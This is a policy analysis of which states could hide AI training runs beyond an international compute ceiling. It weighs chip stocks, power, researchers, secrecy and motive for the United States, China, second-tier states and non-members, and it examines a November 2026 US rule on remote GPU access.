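The best recent figures on where AI computing power is located come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade data show roughly where they go next. Combining these records with estimates of Chinese production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap is widening, with the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何,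 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but the average chip there is only about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Other estimates of China's share of computing power range from 5% to 15%. Epoch AI estimated 15% in May 2025 from the large clusters it knew about. The 5% figure comes from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones.

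| What Epoch AI measured | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power added since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known large clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Computing power by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five American companies | Just over 5% |

Much of the difference comes from what each measure includes. The lowest share is based on 1.16 million H100-equivalents, according to the newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings that to about 1.8 million, or 8% of the world's total at the time. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China publishes little about them.

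Multiplying these shares by the world's total computing power gives rough numbers of chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the data centres Epoch AI was tracking in July had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Starting from 22 million at the end of 2025 and applying the growth rate of 3.3-fold a year in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same total, though both inputs are uncertain.

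| Location | Share | H100-equivalents in mid-2026 | 1% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 32 million | 320,000 |
| China | 10% | 4.4 million | 44,000 |
| Everywhere else | 18% | 8 million | 80,000 |

If inspectors missed 1% of each country's chips, the United States could hide 320,000 H100-equivalents and China 44,000. China would have to hide about 7% of its chips to hide as many as the United States. That might be easier for China than for the United States, since the production records for Huawei's chips are in China. Most published discussion of cheating concentrates on China, but given these numbers, inspectors should probably worry at least as much about the United States.

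The shares may not change much soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will have about 15% of the world's AI computing in 2031 and Europe about 5%, which would leave the United States with more than two-thirds.

### The United States

The United States has far more chips than a secret programme would need. Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 assumed that the government would start a national project and pool the computing of private companies. They calculated that pooling alone would give the project four to five times as much computing as the largest existing one. If the rough total above is right, the country already had more than 27 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. The largest secret programme considered here, with 1.5 million, would need only about 5% of the American stock.

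Berg and Ho did not assume any particular level of secrecy. Their full project would use 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average demand, so nobody could hide it. But some of the powers they expect the government to use would also help a smaller project. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the government can make suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's. It used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic.

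The money would be easy to hide too. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where companies build data centres. The $3 billion cost of 100,000 chips is less than half a per cent of that.

The United States has long experience with classified programmes. The Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until November 1988, although journalists had written about a stealth fighter well before then. American cloud companies also run classified data centres. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans for nearly 1.3 GW of new computing capacity for government agencies, some of it for secret and top secret work. If Amazon filled all of that capacity with chips like those at Colossus 2, it would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

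Amazon's project is the kind of site that a secret American programme could use if an agreement exempted classified buildings from inspection, so China would have good reason to reject such an exemption. No agreement exists, and nobody has suggested that the project would be used to break one.

Private ownership makes secrecy harder. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing power, including their chips abroad. These companies have shareholders, auditors and customers waiting for capacity, and many of them would ask why if a company stopped selling the use of 300,000 chips. However, the government would have few companies to persuade. Epoch AI also finds that the leading AI laboratories don't use most of the world's AI chips, so the government could take some chips without disrupting the laboratories.

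The workforce is an even bigger problem. The best researchers work for companies, and many have publicly criticised an employer this year. Many are also foreign citizens, who generally can't get an American security clearance. The government could hire only cleared citizens, but it would lose some of the strongest researchers. If someone leaked, a free press would publish the story.

The United States might want to cheat because a ceiling would take away the advantage of its larger stock of chips, or because it feared that China was cheating. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation. The commission was proposing an open race at a time when no ceiling was in prospect, so its recommendation is weak evidence of whether a government would break a treaty it had signed. The United States could easily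 assemble a programme but would probably struggle to keep a large one secret for several years, unless the agreement let it keep inspectors out of classified sites.

### China

Either China or the United States could power a secret data centre. In China, 500,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would use only about a thousandth of the country's electricity output. China's main advantage in a secret programme is that it has more steelworks, smelters and other large industrial sites where a data centre could go unnoticed. Its electricity supply would matter more in an open race. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that grid capacity, permits and local opposition increasingly hold back new data centres in the United States.

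China also has skilled researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022 took their first degree in China, although many of them went on to work in the United States. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, as far as they know, China's best models are developed by commercial laboratories rather than the government. A secret programme would therefore need staff from private companies, as an American one would. The Chinese state has more power over such companies and their staff than the American government does, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. It can also censor the press and stop researchers from leaving the country.

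A large bureaucracy leaves records even in a closed state. McFaul and Bresnick, who work at a Washington research centre, studied thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Hundreds of them were requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without registering it. A secret programme, however, would presumably not publish its requests for chips.

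China's main weakness is its supply of chips. A programme with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would take about a third of the country's AI computing power, which Chinese companies would certainly notice. A programme with 50,000 would take about 1%. China is also spending less on data centres than the United States. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese ones in 2025.

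Many of China's chips are foreign, so there are records of them abroad. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stock would be large enough for a serious programme. But these chips would be very hard to hide, because Nvidia has a record of what it sold and journalists know about the warehouses.

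China's growing chip industry will gradually weaken this check. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90% in 2021 to less than 60% in 2025, according to the newsletter that gave the figure for Chinese companies' chips. That dependence could fall to 25% within about five years.

American prosecutors, think tanks and journalists have also spent years looking for chips smuggled into China, and China's own statistics sometimes help them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A Chinese programme would begin under more suspicion than any other state's, except perhaps North Korea's.

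China's motive is hard to judge. A ceiling that stopped both countries would help the one that was behind, so China might gain more than the United States from an agreement that worked. But China might still keep a hidden project as insurance, because it would expect the United States to do the same. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, a frontier training run may matter less to Beijing than Washington assumes, though that could change quickly if Beijing thought a rival was about to build superintelligence.

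China could probably keep a programme of tens of thousands of chips secret for longer than the United States could. It would have much more trouble assembling a million chips without anyone noticing.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI noted in April was generally legal under American export controls. *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and trained their models there on rented servers with Nvidia chips.

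A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is.

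It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone there will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese companies were using. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to bring the controls on remote use into line with those on shipping chips (BIS 2026).

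The rule also gives chipmakers and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This might make it harder for a company to order chips through someone else, as Huawei appears to have done at TSMC.

The rule's most useful effect for an AI agreement would be better records. A data-centre operator now has to find out who ultimately owns a large customer, and the American government learns from the licence application how much computing that customer wants. The rule will be less effective against a front company whose owners are hard to trace, or a customer that splits its orders among several providers. It could also push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, which are harder for outsiders to count.

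The rule is also one-sided, because it gives Washington more information about Chinese computing abroad but gives Beijing none about American computing. China would have little reason to accept a treaty unless it required both governments to disclose the computing that their companies rent in other countries.

### The second tier

Countries other than the United States and China have about 8 million H100-equivalents in total. A programme with 500,000 would need 6% of them, and none of these countries is known to control a large share.

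**The Gulf states** have energy, money and very large building projects. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates with the United States as the best places to invest in data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

But foreign companies own or run many of the chips in the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects by number and 48% by value. Among projects intended for AI, they ran 56% by value. Under international law, a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad, so the US government could order an American operator in the Gulf to keep records or cut off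 a customer. The data end in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals, and no operator could be identified for 36% of the total value.

A Gulf government could seize the chips, but the operator would know at once. The government would then have to run them with few experts of its own, and any foreign staff it hired could leave and reveal the project. The Gulf states therefore fail the tests for having chips within reach and having skilled people.

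**The United Kingdom** has excellent researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind in London, which an American company owns. It can also keep secrets. Thousands of people worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the public did not learn the main secret until 1974, although one of the staff was a Soviet spy. But the country has too few chips. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

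**France** has the same shortage of chips but more spare power. Its nuclear stations let it export an average of about 10 GW in 2024, enough to power several million H100-equivalents. It also has a leading AI company, Mistral. France plans gigawatt-scale data centers, though they will at best match what American companies built years earlier. If they open before an agreement, France could become a more serious candidate.

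**Israel** has skilled engineers, a strong security service and a long record of ambiguity about its nuclear weapons. It might also fear that a hostile neighbour would get advanced AI first. It falls short on chips and, for a large programme, on power. A 1 GW site would need more than a tenth of the country's average electricity supply, and grid operators would have to know about it.

**Japan** makes some of the machines and materials that chip factories depend on, but in May 2025 it had only a marginal share of the world's large AI clusters. It imports most of its energy and relies on the United States for its defence. Japan lacks the chips to try today, and it seems to have little motive to risk its alliance with the United States by cheating.

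**South Korea** would be better placed than any other second-tier state to make undeclared AI chips, because Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix is another leading memory maker. However, its factories still need ASML's machines. It also lacks a sufficient stock of existing chips, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major AI data centre operating there. South Korea probably lacks a motive too, and the United States has leverage as its main ally. In the 1970s, American pressure helped persuade it to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme.

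**India** has a large pool of engineers, and Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of data-centre projects there with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that India would rise from fifth to second in their ranking if it could finish projects a year sooner. American intelligence missed India's preparations for nuclear tests in 1998. For now the country falls short on chips, because it imports advanced ones and has no plant that could make substitutes.

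**Russia** has abundant energy, giant aluminium smelters that could disguise a data centre, and a history of secretly violating treaties. It would also have a strong motive if its rivals were far ahead. But it lacks the chips, because it has no advanced chip industry and export controls restrict what it can buy. It is also short of technical experts, many of whom left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Stealing a finished model would suit Russia much better than training one.

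### North Korea and the limits of willingness

North Korea has been more willing than any of these states to break agreements and endure sanctions. It keeps its population isolated, and few people there could expose a secret project and escape punishment.

North Korea may have the money for a secret programme. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would buy 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each, enough for a slow programme. But a seller would have to deliver thousands of servers to one of the most closely watched countries in the world. The chips would also need about 80 MW, including cooling, in a country that generates only about 3 GW on average and has frequent power cuts.

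North Korea would then need a few hundred people who could train a large model and keep the machines working without spare parts from Nvidia. It has skilled hackers, but nothing public suggests that it has a frontier AI team. A hidden group could probably train small models or adapt a downloaded one. There is no evidence that North Korea could pass a ceiling near today's frontier. A ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's would be easier to pass secretly, because the few hundred chips needed would fit in a small building.

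### Using an ally or a company as cover

A state that fears inspections at home could put its programme in another country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activities that a country's companies control and activities on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, have nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one comes from production in Switzerland. A government doesn't control an activity just because one of its country's companies does, or just because the activity is on its territory.

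An agreement that counted chips only by territory would therefore miss a programme that one state ran in another. The United States has the most opportunities to run one abroad, since Richardson and colleagues' data include 26 countries with recorded investment by American operators but not Chinese ones. The reverse is true in eight countries, though that number is probably too low because information about Chinese companies' projects is harder to find.

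The host government would almost certainly have to know about a large site, because it controls the land, the grid and the border, so two governments would have to keep the secret instead of one. The CIA opened a secret prison in Poland in December 2002, and The Washington Post revealed that such prisons existed in eastern Europe in November 2005. A prison needs no special equipment and very few staff, so a data centre might be hard to keep secret for three years.

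The host country would also gain power over the state training there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a country with important American data centres could use them as leverage in a dispute. A host that could expose a treaty violation would have even more leverage. Attack is another risk. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East, and Brookings describes data centres as "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable". A state that wanted to keep its training secret would usually choose its own territory.

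A private company offers a different kind of cover. It can buy chips, hire researchers and build a data centre for ordinary commercial reasons, and nobody will be surprised when it keeps its methods secret. The state could then ask a small team inside the company to do the forbidden work.

Megaspeed's ownership is still unclear, which would suit a state that wanted to hide its training. But C4ADS (2026) notes that Bloomberg and The New York Times identified the company as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and imports on that scale attract attention. A well-known company with real customers would be better cover than a new one with billions of dollars of unexplained orders, though it would also have more employees who might talk.

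### States outside the agreement

A state that never signed an agreement would break no promise by training beyond the ceiling, and it could refuse to admit inspectors. It might still hide the work, because the members could cut off its supplies, sabotage its computers or, under an agreement as strict as the one MIRI imagines, threaten to destroy the site. It would have to worry about satellites and spies, but not about chip registers or inspections.

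The main difficulty for a state outside the agreement would be getting chips. If the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all joined, the members would control nearly every important step in making them. An outsider would have to rely on the chips it had when the agreement began, smuggling, or slow domestic production. The members could also treat every chip shipment to it as suspicious, which would be simpler than checking how a member used its declared chips.

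The exceptions are the United States and China. If either stayed out of the agreement, it would have enough chips to train openly, and the other would probably not accept a ceiling for long.

A state outside the agreement could also host a programme for a member. The member would supply chips and researchers, and the outsider would keep inspectors away. To prevent this, an agreement would have to ban members from helping outsiders as well as from training beyond the ceiling themselves. Inspectors would also have to account for every chip a member exported.

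### The states compared

The table rates each state for a programme that would use at least tens of thousands of chips to exceed a ceiling near today's frontier. An "m" marks a rating based mainly on published measurements or statistical estimates. All other ratings are judgements, including all those for secrecy and motive.

| State | Chips within reach | Spare power | Skilled people | Keeping secrets | Motive to cheat |
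|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very strong (m) | Strong (m) | Very strong | Medium | Medium |
| China | Medium (m) | Very strong (m) | Strong (m) | Strong | Medium |
| Gulf states | Medium, but often under foreign control | Strong | Weak | Medium | Weak |
| United Kingdom | Weak (m) | Medium | Strong | Medium | Weak |
| France | Weak (m) | Strong (m) | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Israel | Weak | Weak (m) | Strong | Strong | Medium |
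| Japan | Weak (m) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| South Korea | Weak now, with potential to make its own | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| India | Weak | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Russia | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| North Korea | Very weak | Weak (m) | Weak | Very strong | Strong |
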